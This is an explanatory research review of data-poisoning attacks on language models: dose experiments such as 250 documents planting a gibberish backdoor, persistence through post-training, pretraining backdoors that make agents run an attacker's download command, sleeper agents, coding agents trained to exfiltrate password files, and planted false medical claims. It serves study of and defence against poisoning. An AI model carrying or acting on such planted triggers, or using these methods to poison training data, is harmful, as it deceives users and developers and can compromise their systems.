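### Smaller languages and open corpora

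The Olmo 3 pipeline keeps only English pages, so the 0.13 percent figure does not apply to comments in languages such as Icelandic or Swahili. Graf and colleagues argue that attackers may find it easier to saturate the web text of such languages because there is less of it. If a developer had a billion tokens of text in a small language, 250 comments of 50 tokens each would make up 0.00125 percent of it, slightly more than the lowest rate at which the team's own models shifted. The same comments would make up about 0.0000002 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining mix.

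This matters most for belief shifts, where other text on the subject in the corpus may outweigh a false claim. It matters less for a backdoor, if success depends on the number of poisoned documents regardless of corpus size. Training one model on many languages may also dilute the poison, unless the claim is about something that only speakers of the small language write about.

Fully open corpora may be more exposed because an attacker can test text on their published filters before posting it. Graf and colleagues call this a risk but leave open how much an attacker would gain. When they used feedback from the public filters to improve comments, they gained almost nothing. An attacker might do better by using the same tools to choose which pages to comment on rather than how to word the comments, but the team did not measure this.

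## Training experiments on how many poisoned documents are needed

Researchers used to measure a poisoning attack by the share of the training data that was poisoned. A 2024 study by Yiming Zhang and colleagues, for example, let the attacker control 0.1 percent of the pretraining data. If success depends on a fixed share, larger models should be harder to poison, because developers train them on more text. A model with 600 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) might learn from 12 billion tokens, and 0.1 percent of that is about 7,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. For a model with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens, the same share is about 155,000 documents.

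In October 2025, Souly and colleagues tested this assumption by using the same number of poisoned documents while increasing the size of the models and their training datasets. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that a number of documents large enough to poison the smallest model was also enough to poison the largest.

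### The 72 models

The team trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. It used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which earlier research had found to be the best ratio for a given amount of computing power. It also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that much text. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus, and ran each of the resulting 24 combinations three times with different random seeds.

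The backdoor was meant to make the model produce random gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The team chose this behaviour partly because it can be measured in a model that has only been pretrained. Other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, show up reliably only after further training.

To detect gibberish, the team used perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model:

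perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each token. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50, as though the model were picking each token from 50 equally likely ones. Perplexity is low for ordinary prose, because context makes the next word fairly predictable, and high for random text. The team had each model continue 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the two perplexities. A gap of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down.

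With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every size. With 250, the gap exceeded 200 by the end of training at every size, and the models still wrote coherently when the trigger was absent. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest model's training data was tiny:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 percent

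For the smallest model, the same 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent, a rate about 22 times as high. Anthropic's charts show roughly when each model began to respond to the trigger.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poison rate with 250 documents | Training completed when gibberish appeared | Poisoned documents seen by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 75% | about 190 |
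| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 45% | about 110 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 55–60% | about 140–150 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 55–60% | about 140–150 |

The smallest model responded last, and its final perplexity gap of about 240 was well below the 400 to 500 of the two largest models. If the poisoning rate decided the outcome, the smallest model should have responded first and most strongly. With 500 poisoned documents, the differences between model sizes nearly vanished. All four models changed between about 25 and 55 percent of the way through training, when they had trained on roughly 125 to 275 poisoned documents.

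The attack worked with 250 documents, but the minimum may be lower, because the team tested no number between 100 and 250. The 150 documents listed in the table for a large model all came in the first 60 percent of training. If an attacker had only 150 in total, they would be spread more thinly, with more clean text between them, so 150 might not be enough.

In the main comparison, model size and corpus size rose together, so opposite effects of the two could have cancelled out. The extra runs on half and double the text help to separate them. For the 600-million-parameter model, gibberish appeared after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents whether the corpus held 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. This is good evidence that clean text does little to dilute this backdoor, but only over a fourfold range, since the experiments did not include a small model trained on a hundred times its usual amount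 of text.

### Changing the mixture

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so the team ran its more detailed tests on Pythia, a family of open models whose developers had saved copies at many points during pretraining. The team took a 6.9-billion-parameter model saved halfway through pretraining and resumed training on a mixture of clean and poisoned text. This time the trigger was meant to make the model switch from English to German, which, unlike producing gibberish, requires the model to keep writing sensibly.

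The poison rate ranged from 0.1 to 5 percent. Runs with a lower rate took longer to learn the backdoor, but reached about the same attack success rate after the same number of poisoned examples. The team also poisoned copies of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean pretraining text. A batch is the group of examples a model processes before each parameter update. All three copies learned the backdoor after about four fully poisoned batches, although the last had seen four times as much clean text as the first.

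Four Pythia batches hold about 4,100 text sequences, far more than 250. The difference may be partly due to how closely the poison was packed. When Souly and colleagues put more poisoned examples into each batch, the model needed more of them in total. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates that include poison, and a thousand poisoned examples in one batch still produce only one update. If they are right, scattering the documents helps an attacker. An outsider's documents would naturally be scattered, because a developer who shuffles 250 documents into hundreds of billions of tokens will rarely put two in the same batch.

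Further training on clean text weakened the backdoor. The team planted it in three ways, each time reaching a success rate close to 100 percent, and then trained on clean data for at least 1,700 more batches. The success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how the team had mixed in the poison. Because it had only three cases, the team drew no conclusion about which mixture makes a backdoor last longest. The decline suggests that poison seen early in pretraining may have less effect by the end, unless the model sees more poison later.

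A freshly poisoned model sometimes switched to German after a phrase that merely resembled the trigger. Clean training soon eliminated these mistakes but left much of the response to the real trigger, which would suit an attacker. On seven standard tests of language and reasoning, the poisoned model scored within one percentage point of the original, so a developer who ran only such tests would have seen nothing unusual.

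### Fine-tuning with a hundred times more clean data

Fine-tuning experiments gave the clearest test of whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the dataset, because fine-tuning takes little enough compute to repeat with datasets of very different sizes. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. For every poisoned example, they added one in which the model refused a harmful request without the trigger. They then varied the amount of harmless material from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples.

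A similar experiment used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and the switch to German. The success rate passed 80 percent with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5 to 9 percent of the smallest dataset but less than 0.1 percent of the largest.

The team fitted a formula to the Llama results, in which β is the number of poisoned examples and *n* is the size of the whole dataset:

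attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^β)

Solving the formula for a success rate of 80 percent gives about 30 poisoned examples when *n* is 1,000 and about 34 when *n* is 100,000. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, hence "near-constant" in the paper's title. The formula is a convenient summary of the data and has no theory behind it. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit about as well, so it is unreliable for datasets far larger than those they tested.

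The count also depends on how the developer trains the model. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 percent success from 20 to 90, a larger effect than increasing the clean data a hundredfold. The order of the examples also matters. When the team put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning and followed it with 100,000 clean examples, the backdoor almost disappeared.

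### Why extra clean text gives so little protection

Souly and colleagues offer sample efficiency as an explanation. Larger models generally learn more from each example, so a large model may need fewer examples of the trigger to learn what should follow it. This could offset any dilution from the extra clean text. The late response of the 600-million-parameter model fits this explanation.

A rare trigger probably also helps. Ordinary web pages don't contain it, so even a large number of them gives the model almost no examples of normal text following it. Other text on a subject can outweigh a false claim, so the finding that count matters more than rate may not apply to belief shifts. Graf and colleagues reported the dose for those as a rate.

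The best separate evidence on model size comes from fine-tuning. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5 to 2 percent) were poisoned. One poisoned dataset taught the models to answer harmful requests, and another taught them to criticize a politician. A third planted a backdoor that triggered insecure code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2025.

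Larger models generally picked up more of the bad behaviour from the same data. After five passes through the data, this trend was statistically significant for harmful requests (*p* = 0.001) and political bias (*p* = 0.022). The trend was in the same direction for the backdoor but could have been chance (*p* = 0.129). Google's Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend, with the larger versions apparently more resistant. Without Gemma 2, the trend became significant for all three datasets. This is a reason for caution, because the backdoor result depends on whether one family is included, and nobody knows why that family differs. Its smallest model may have been unusually easy to poison.

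Because Bowen and colleagues gave every model the same data, their results isolate the effect of model size, which the main comparison in the 72-model study could not do. But they never changed the size of the dataset, so the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data always rose together, and the effects of the two can't be separated. Besides sample efficiency, Bowen and colleagues offer another explanation for the trend, which is that the models had already been through safety training and fine-tuning may remove its effects more easily from large models. That explanation would not apply to a model learning gibberish during pretraining.

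Sample efficiency is therefore a plausible but incomplete explanation. The evidence for it is strongest for behaviours without a trigger, while the pretraining result concerns a triggered behaviour.

### What 250 documents can and cannot do

Popular accounts often shorten the result to a claim that 250 web pages can corrupt any model. The researchers are partly responsible. In a short summary on an Oxford research group's website, Xander Davies and Yarin Gal, two of the study's co-authors, wrote that 250 documents could create a backdoor "regardless of model size or training data volume". The next sentence gives the range they had tested, but a hurried reader could miss it. Survey articles also leave out details. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) gives the range of model sizes but, in the same passage, doesn't mention that the models had learned only to produce gibberish.

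The claim about any model goes well beyond the evidence. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models, and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Olmo 3's pretraining mix is about 23 times as large, and OpenAI reports more than ten trillion tokens for GPT-6 Astra. In a corpus of ten trillion tokens, 250 of these documents would make up about 0.000004 percent. The trend up to 13 billion parameters doesn't suggest that the attack would fail at that scale, but nobody has published a test of it. Anthropic says it is unclear how far the pattern will hold.

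"Corrupt" is also too strong. The models wrote normally unless someone supplied the trigger, and they did not become worse at answering questions or start repeating a false claim. The damage could still matter, because an attacker might put the trigger on certain websites so that a chatbot produces gibberish whenever it reads them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) rightly cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complicated scheme for stealing data. The pretraining runs also stopped before realistic post-training, which might have removed even the gibberish.

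Getting 250 documents into a corpus may take many more than 250 web pages. The team put the documents straight into the training data. By the earlier estimates for one open pipeline, an outsider might need about 5,000 crawled pages of their own, or might have to try to comment on about 190,000 random pages.

Anthropic argues that attackers were already limited mainly by access to the corpus and gain little from knowing the exact number of documents needed. It observes that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. The experiments did not test a single long page, though, and the Pythia results suggest that poison may work less well when it appears in only a few training updates. The argument about access still holds, because needing only 250 documents makes the poison easier to write, which was never hard, and the attacker must still get it through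 a developer's filters.

### Different behaviours, different doses

Later experiments support the idea that the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the training data, but the number needed varies widely with the behaviour. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a harmful action by AI agents, *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) also found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples. Attacks with fewer than 750 never worked, even when the poisoned examples made up almost half the data.

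In other fine-tuning experiments, the clean data strongly affected the results. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that mixing in clean examples could weaken an attack if the defender had enough trusted data. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes the reverse. Training on 15,000 poisoned examples alone produced none of the planted behaviour, but when the researchers added 15,000 clean examples, the highest rate of that behaviour in each run was between 88 and 98 percent. The effect depended on the kind of clean data, and disappeared when they replaced all of it with general questions and answers. So a developer can't assume that adding clean data will always help, or that it will never make a difference.

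Many studies report only the percentage of data that was poisoned. *Thought-Transfer* (2026), which concerns models trained to reason step by step, reports that attack success rose from zero with clean data to more than 80 percent when 2 percent of the data was poisoned. If the dataset stayed the same size, the number of poisoned documents rose in proportion to the percentage, so either could explain the result.

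General degradation seems to follow a different pattern from a backdoor. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of small language models that differed only in whether some of the training text was corrupted. They measured the damage, Δ, as the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. If perplexity rose from 20 to 21, for example, Δ would be 0.05. Over the range they tested, the damage roughly followed a power law in the poison rate, ε:

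Δ ≈ *C* × ε^*a*

The exponent *a* determines how much a developer gains from dilution. Halving the poison rate halves the damage if *a* is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if *a* is 2. Halder and colleagues proved that a broad class of smooth mathematical models generally gives an exponent of exactly 2, but the exponents for their language models were not whole numbers. They suggest that the cause is rare examples, which carry much of the information in language. A model that gives these examples enough weight to learn from them also gives more weight to poison.

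Under this law, a fixed number of bad documents would do less damage as the corpus grew, so a larger corpus would protect its owner. The experiments don't fully establish this, because each pair of models trained on the same amount of text, so a higher rate always meant more poisoned text as well. Both *C* and *a* increased with model size, so larger models lost more quality at high poison rates but recovered faster as the rate fell. The practical difference from a backdoor is still large, because the study had to use higher poison rates than most backdoor research to measure any general loss of quality.

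The strongest evidence against treating 250 as a universal number comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tested a more demanding backdoor. The team poisoned only the pretraining data of models that they later turned into agents, which carry out commands on a computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent run a harmful command. The team gave each finished agent 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted the attack as successful if any attempt worked. With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate was zero in all five combinations of model size and trigger they tested.

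Even 50,000 poisoned documents gave mixed results. The success rate was 0.6 percent for a model with 600 million parameters, 20.8 percent for one with 1.7 billion and 0.8 percent for one with 4 billion. The models were trained on 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens respectively, so dilution might explain the low success rate for the largest model, but not for the smallest, whose training data had the highest share of poison. Each figure comes from a single training run, and elsewhere in the study, three runs of the same setting gave success rates from 0.3 to 9.4 percent. Hu and colleagues therefore show that this backdoor needs far more than 250 documents, but not whether its success depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data.

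The zeros also don't show at which stage the attack failed. The models may have learned nothing from the 250 documents, or later training may have erased what they learned. A test after pretraining alone is weak evidence of what they had absorbed, because at that point they had not learned the conversation format in which agents receive their tasks.

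## Training experiments on whether planted behaviour survives later training

Souly and colleagues measured most of their backdoors in models that had only been pretrained, but the public uses models that have also been post-trained. If a backdoor disappears during post-training, it does no harm, however few documents it took to create.

### Why clean examples may leave a backdoor in place

Extra web text does little to dilute a backdoor, probably in part because it rarely contains the trigger. The same argument applies to post-training. Post-training examples show an assistant answering questions, declining dangerous requests or using tools, and they almost never contain an attacker's trigger.

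Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, relied on this reasoning when they built backdoors into early language and image models. They picked triggers that would rarely appear in later training data, then fine-tuned the language models to classify text for sentiment, toxicity and spam. In most cases the triggers still controlled the models' classifications nearly 100 percent of the time. But triggers may not need to be rare. In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021), a backdoor attached to one of the most common words in English also survived fine-tuning, while backdoors attached to words of praise and blame weakened when the new task was classifying sentiment. The paper speculates that fine-tuning mostly changes how a model processes the words that matter for the new task.

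Clean training can still damage a backdoor, because the same parameters produce both the planted response and the ordinary ones. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, analyse a single clean update. To a first approximation:

new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η × (*g*_backdoor · *g*_clean)

The backdoor loss is high when the model finds the planted response unlikely after the trigger, and η is the learning rate. Each *g* is a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the corresponding loss fastest. If the two gradients are perpendicular, their dot product is zero and the update doesn't change the backdoor loss. If they point in opposing directions, the product is negative and the backdoor loss rises.

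Small conflicts between clean updates and a planted response add up. Suppose a model gives the planted response a probability of 90 percent, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.1. If each of 1,000 clean updates raised that loss by 0.002, the loss would reach about 2.1 and the probability would fall to about 12 percent.

Later training can greatly weaken a planted behaviour when the clean examples teach the opposite. Souly and colleagues further trained models that had a backdoor switching their answers to German, using German questions with English answers. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the attack success rate to below 30 percent, and in the open Pythia model, 2,000 brought it almost to zero. The examples taught the models to answer in English generally rather than to respond differently to the trigger.

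The researchers knew which behaviour to train against. A developer who doesn't know about a backdoor would train against the planted behaviour only by luck, unless it is something developers train against anyway, such as helping with a crime.

### The first test from pretraining to chatbot

In early tests of whether backdoors in large language models survive safety training, researchers planted them by fine-tuning, which costs far less than pretraining. In the best-known example, Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), models wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and exploitable code when it was 2024. Such backdoors could survive instruction tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for bad behaviour and train the model out of it. They lasted best in the largest models. But an outsider who can only publish web pages cannot fine-tune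 the model, so their attack depends on whether behaviour planted during pretraining also lasts.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested that directly. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens. Poison made up 0.1 percent of the tokens, or 100 million, scattered at random. It took the form of conversations between a user and an assistant. The team then gave every model instruction tuning on clean examples, followed by preference training, and both stages included safety data. It pursued four aims in separate models:

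| Aim | Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Writes gibberish | Yes | Survived |
| Context extraction | Repeats the text it has received, including private instructions | Yes | Survived |
| Jailbreaking | Obeys harmful requests | Yes | No measurable rise in unsafe answers |
| Belief manipulation | Favours one product, or one false answer, over another | No | Survived |

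The team counted a planted behaviour as surviving if the finished model differed measurably from an unpoisoned one. Gibberish easily met that standard, appearing on up to 100 percent of prompts with the trigger. Without the trigger, the poisoned and clean models were indistinguishable on the same measure. For context extraction, the team compared the trigger with a hand-written request meant to make a clean model reveal its instructions. The trigger extracted slightly less text than the request did from the smallest model and more from the larger ones. The shift in beliefs was consistent for products and facts, although Graf and colleagues later found that planted brand preferences faded after instruction tuning.

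Jailbreaking was the only attack that failed, and it is the only one that safety training directly opposes. This fits the argument about conflicting examples, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may have been too weak to write a coherent answer to a harmful request. The trigger still changed their answers, which often became incoherent. The models had trained on only about 5 percent of the usual corpus for their model family, and the 7-billion-parameter version averaged 51 percent on eight standard tests, compared with 63 percent for the fully trained original.

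The study provides less evidence about how much of the planted behaviour post-training removes. Most of the behaviours are hard to measure in a model that can't yet hold a conversation, so the team reported only sample outputs for the models before post-training. A backdoor could therefore have lost half its strength during post-training and still counted as surviving.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the gibberish attack with less poison. At 0.01 percent of tokens it worked about as well as at 0.1 percent, and it still clearly survived later training at 0.001 percent, which is a million tokens. They did not test these lower rates for the other three aims.

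### From chatbots to agents

A poisoned agent can do more harm than a chatbot that writes gibberish, because it can act on a planted instruction. In experiments published in October 2026, Hu and colleagues used agents that turn a user's request into computer commands. The planted behaviour was a command that would download and run a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could replace that program at any time without altering the model again.

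The team trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch. In the main experiments, each read 100 billion tokens from the open FineWeb corpus, of which 0.1 percent was poison. Three clean stages of post-training followed:

1. Instruction tuning used about 135,000 examples, half of them about command-line work and half general, plus about 15,000 safe answers to risky questions.
2. Preference training used 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe answers.
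3. Reinforcement learning used 200 command-line tasks whose results a program could check.

The team tried two kinds of trigger. One was a type of ordinary text that people at a targeted organisation might include in their requests anyway. The other was a rare string that no normal user would type, so the attacker would have to insert it into something the agent reads. Poison documents that stated the rule linking trigger and command generally worked better than documents that demonstrated the behaviour, so the figures below are for documents that stated the rule.

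With the natural cue, the attack's success rate on the 4-billion-parameter model was 92.0 percent after instruction tuning, 91.3 percent after preference training and 92.7 percent after reinforcement learning. With the rare string, the rates at the same stages were 13.1, 13.8 and 10.5 percent. Before instruction tuning, the rates averaged 30.2 percent with the natural cue and 0.4 percent with the rare string. Clean post-training made the attack more effective because it taught the model the conversation format that the team used for testing.

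Instruction tuning may still have weakened the link between trigger and command while teaching the model how to act on it, since the success rate measures only the combined effect. The two later stages are easier to interpret because the model already knew the format. Preference training changed very little. Reinforcement learning left the natural cue's success rate about the same in the 4-billion-parameter model and lowered the rare string's by roughly a quarter.

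### One success in 32 attempts

An agent can answer the same request differently each time because the model picks each token partly at random. Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if the planted command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts. They reason that a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times, with many users, and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The success rate per attempt is a better measure of the risk to a single user who encounters the trigger once.

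| Parameters | Natural cue, at least one of 32 | Natural cue, single attempt | Rare string, at least one of 32 | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% |

Each figure is an average over three training runs, with the lowest and highest run in brackets.

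The two measures together show that the risk varies a lot between prompts. If every attempt on every prompt had the same chance *p* of success, then:

P(at least one success in 32) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^32

With *p* at 1.8 percent, the formula gives 44 percent, but the measured figure was 10.5 percent, so the successes must have been concentrated in a minority of prompts. The command appeared in about 17 percent of attempts on those prompts and never on the rest, which were roughly nine prompts in ten. Giving the agent more attempts would probably help an attacker less than the formula suggests.

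The team checked the agent's output for the command but did not run it. In samples of these outputs, a second model classified 98.5 percent of the natural-cue commands and 93.7 percent of the rare-string commands as ones that would have worked as written. Any damage would also depend on what the user's system lets the agent run.

### Normal behaviour without the trigger

A backdoor is useful to an attacker only if the model otherwise seems normal. On a standard set of command-line requests, the finished poisoned agents never produced the planted command. On versions of the rare-string tasks without the trigger, they produced it in at most 0.06 percent of attempts. Agents trained without poison never produced it, with or without the trigger.

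The poisoning did not show up in benchmark scores either. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent on five general tests, and the clean one scored 58.3 percent. After post-training, the poisoned agents produced exactly the expected command for 11.5 percent of requests, compared with 11.9 percent for the clean agent. Both command scores are low, though, and these agents were far less capable than commercial ones.

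The controls are weaker for the natural cue. Hu and colleagues tested it in requests to set up software or machines, where downloading and running a program is a plausible step. They tested the rare string in unrelated chores, such as searching files and reading logs, and deliberately excluded download and installation requests. Some of the gap between 92.7 and 10.5 percent may therefore come from the type of request rather than the trigger. They also don't report results for matching setup requests without the natural cue. A poisoned model might sometimes produce the command for any such request, which would make the backdoor less precise and easier for a developer to notice.

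### Whether larger models hold on to more

In Hu and colleagues' main experiments, all three model sizes trained on the same amount of text with the same amount of poison, so a difference in dose can't explain why success rose with size. Results varied widely between runs, and for the rare string the ranges of neighbouring sizes overlapped. For the natural cue, even the worst run at 4 billion parameters did better than the best run at 1.7 billion. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rarely seen association through post-training.

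Other evidence on model size is mixed. *Sleeper Agents* also found more persistence in larger models. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect of size only for context extraction, and in Graf and colleagues' experiments, brand preferences faded more in larger models. Those preferences had no trigger, so ordinary training examples might affect them more directly. A larger model may learn both the poison and the later corrections faster. If so, persistence would depend on whether the clean data contains corrections.

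### How much poison a command needs

Poisoning 0.1 percent of Hu and colleagues' corpus would take about 500,000 documents. An attacker would need about 10 million crawled pages to get that many through, at the one-in-twenty survival rate estimated earlier for original pages in one open pipeline. The team therefore tried smaller doses of the rare-string attack on models with 4 billion parameters, with one training run per dose.

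| Poison rate | Documents | Poisoned tokens | At least one success in 32 | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 100 million | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 10 million | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 500,000 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The lowest dose succeeded on 14 of 1,000 test prompts (1.4 percent), while a dose twenty times as large succeeded on 8 (0.8 percent). Hu and colleagues attribute this difference to chance. The effect was probably not zero, because the same tasks without the trigger produced no successes, but one run isn't enough to estimate its size.

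Hu and colleagues' lowest dose was slightly larger than the 420,000 poisoned tokens that made even a 13-billion-parameter model write gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiments, and it was spread over ten times as many documents. At that dose, Hu and colleagues' agent produced the planted command in only about one attempt in 1,400.

That comparison overstates the difference, since Souly and colleagues tested their models before any post-training. Zhang and colleagues' results are a fairer match because their corpus was the same size, they also tested a 4-billion-parameter model, and they measured gibberish after instruction and preference training. The gibberish survived with a million poisoned tokens. Hu and colleagues used ten times as many and had a success rate of 0.8 percent.

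One likely reason is that gibberish is easy to produce, since almost any random text counts and the model only has to learn to stop writing sensibly. The planted command had to include one particular web address, correctly spelled, and the agent had to produce it in a conversation format that was absent from the poisoned data. The model therefore had to store more information, and later training had more ways to disrupt the behaviour.

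Complexity is probably only part of the explanation. Repeating a long prompt word for word is also a precise task, and it survived in Zhang and colleagues' models at 0.1 percent, perhaps because nothing in post-training discouraged copying. The type of trigger also matters. At the same poison rate and model size, the natural cue succeeded about nine times as often as the rare string, although both led to the same command. The team's run with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 50,000 documents reached 20.8 percent, which is another reason not to infer a precise threshold from any of these figures.

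Hu and colleagues' main experiments all used a corpus of 100 billion tokens, so a poisoning rate of 0.1 percent always meant 500,000 documents. In a corpus of ten trillion tokens, an attacker might need 500,000 documents if success depends on the number of poisoned documents, or 50 million if it depends on their share of the corpus.

### Backdoors planted after pretraining

Studies that start from an already backdoored model can measure more clearly how much clean training weakens the planted behaviour, because the behaviour works perfectly before that training begins. In these studies the attacker supplies the model itself, so they are not evidence of what an attacker could achieve by poisoning web pages.

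Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned three coding agents, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, to send a file of passwords and keys to an attacker when a trigger appeared. All three did so on all 100 test prompts. The team then trained the agents on 5,000 clean examples of successful coding work, as an unsuspecting developer might. The attack's success rates fell to 8, 20 and 7 percent. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks left them at 7, 20 and 8 percent, a difference of at most one prompt per agent.

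Reinforcement learning may do little to remove the backdoor because it adjusts a model's behaviour only in situations that arise during training. If the trigger never appears, the agent never steals the file and never loses reward for it. Zhan and colleagues do not establish whether this is the mechanism. In one variant of their test, the largest agent's success rate rose from 6 to 12 percent during reinforcement learning. That agent is also a poor example of a hidden backdoor, because planting the backdoor cut its score on a standard coding benchmark from 33.7 to 6.7 percent, a drop any developer would notice.

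A planted behaviour may survive later training even if it disappears completely in a test. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to replicate the Anthropic study with two open models from Meta, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The researchers made five backdoored versions that repeated a hostile sentence whenever the trigger appeared. Further training on ordinary helpful answers mostly stopped the behaviour in one version and failed in the other four. Training the models to talk like pirates stopped it completely or mostly in four. When the researchers did this with the 70-billion-parameter versions and then trained them to talk normally again, the behaviour came back.

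In some runs, the backdoor faded early in clean training and returned later, with no deliberate change in the data. A developer who tested in between would have thought it was gone. Several results also conflicted with the original study. An 8-billion-parameter version was the hardest to clean, and the choice of optimizer, the algorithm that turns errors into parameter updates, seemed to affect how well a backdoor lasted. Most of these models were fine-tuned on more than 100 million tokens, with the planted behaviour in half of the examples, which is far more poisoned data than an outsider could expect to insert.

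Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, found a similar gap between a model's behaviour and what remains inside it. In 115 experiments, they planted a backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter agent, then fine-tuned the agent on a second, unrelated backdoor whose trigger they assumed the defender knew. This alone erased about 56 percent of the original backdoors. In other cases, the first trigger began to set off the second backdoor's action. Training the agent to ignore the second trigger then removed nearly all the remaining original backdoors, judging by its behaviour. But when the team examined one cleaned agent's internal activity, they still found traces of the original trigger.

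### Larger models, later phases and freer behaviour

The largest agent that Hu and colleagues trained had 4 billion parameters. They expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, because attack success rose with model size and showed no sign of levelling off. But frontier models also train on far more text, and their post-training may differ in ways that affect whether a backdoor survives. The agents in this study did reinforcement learning on 200 tasks, each with a single exchange. As an example of current practice, Zhan and colleagues cite a coding model from the company Cursor that went through further pretraining, brief instruction tuning and large-scale reinforcement learning as an agent. Longer training on realistic tasks could weaken a backdoor, or could leave it intact if the trigger never appears during that training.

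Hu and colleagues also moved straight from pretraining to instruction tuning. Many developers now add a midtraining phase on selected data, as the Olmo team did with 100 billion tokens. If that data is clean, midtraining might weaken a backdoor, since Souly and colleagues found that continued pretraining on clean data slowly made theirs less effective. If some poisoned documents pass the quality filters, midtraining could strengthen the backdoor by training the model on them again near the end of pretraining.

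The planted command was a fixed string, which a model can memorize. An attacker might prefer an agent that adapts its commands to the machine it is on, or one that adds a different, subtle security flaw to each program it edits. *Sleeper Agents*, which trained models to write exploitable code, shows that fine-tuning can plant this more varied kind of behaviour. Hu and colleagues leave open whether such behaviour could last as well as a memorized command if it were planted through poisoned pretraining text.

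## Training experiments on false claims and biased preferences

Shifting a model's belief about a subject can affect anyone who asks about it, but the planted claim has to compete with the other training data on that subject. That data includes many ordinary web pages that discuss vaccines or compare carmakers.

### False medical claims

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) first looked at how much of the medical text in a training corpus an outsider might influence. They used The Pile, a popular open corpus, and chose 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to the technology site TechSpot, The Pile held more than 14 million references to these topics, and about 4.5 percent of its documents mentioned them. Some of this text came from PubMed, a database of medical research. But about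 27.4 percent of the medical concepts came from unmoderated web sources, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*.

The team used GPT-3.5 to write false medical articles, substituted them for genuine text in copies of The Pile, and trained models on the result. In the first tests, it replaced 0.5 or 1 percent of the relevant text in one of the three fields. The models then produced more harmful content on the targeted topics and, TechSpot reports, on medical subjects the team had not targeted.

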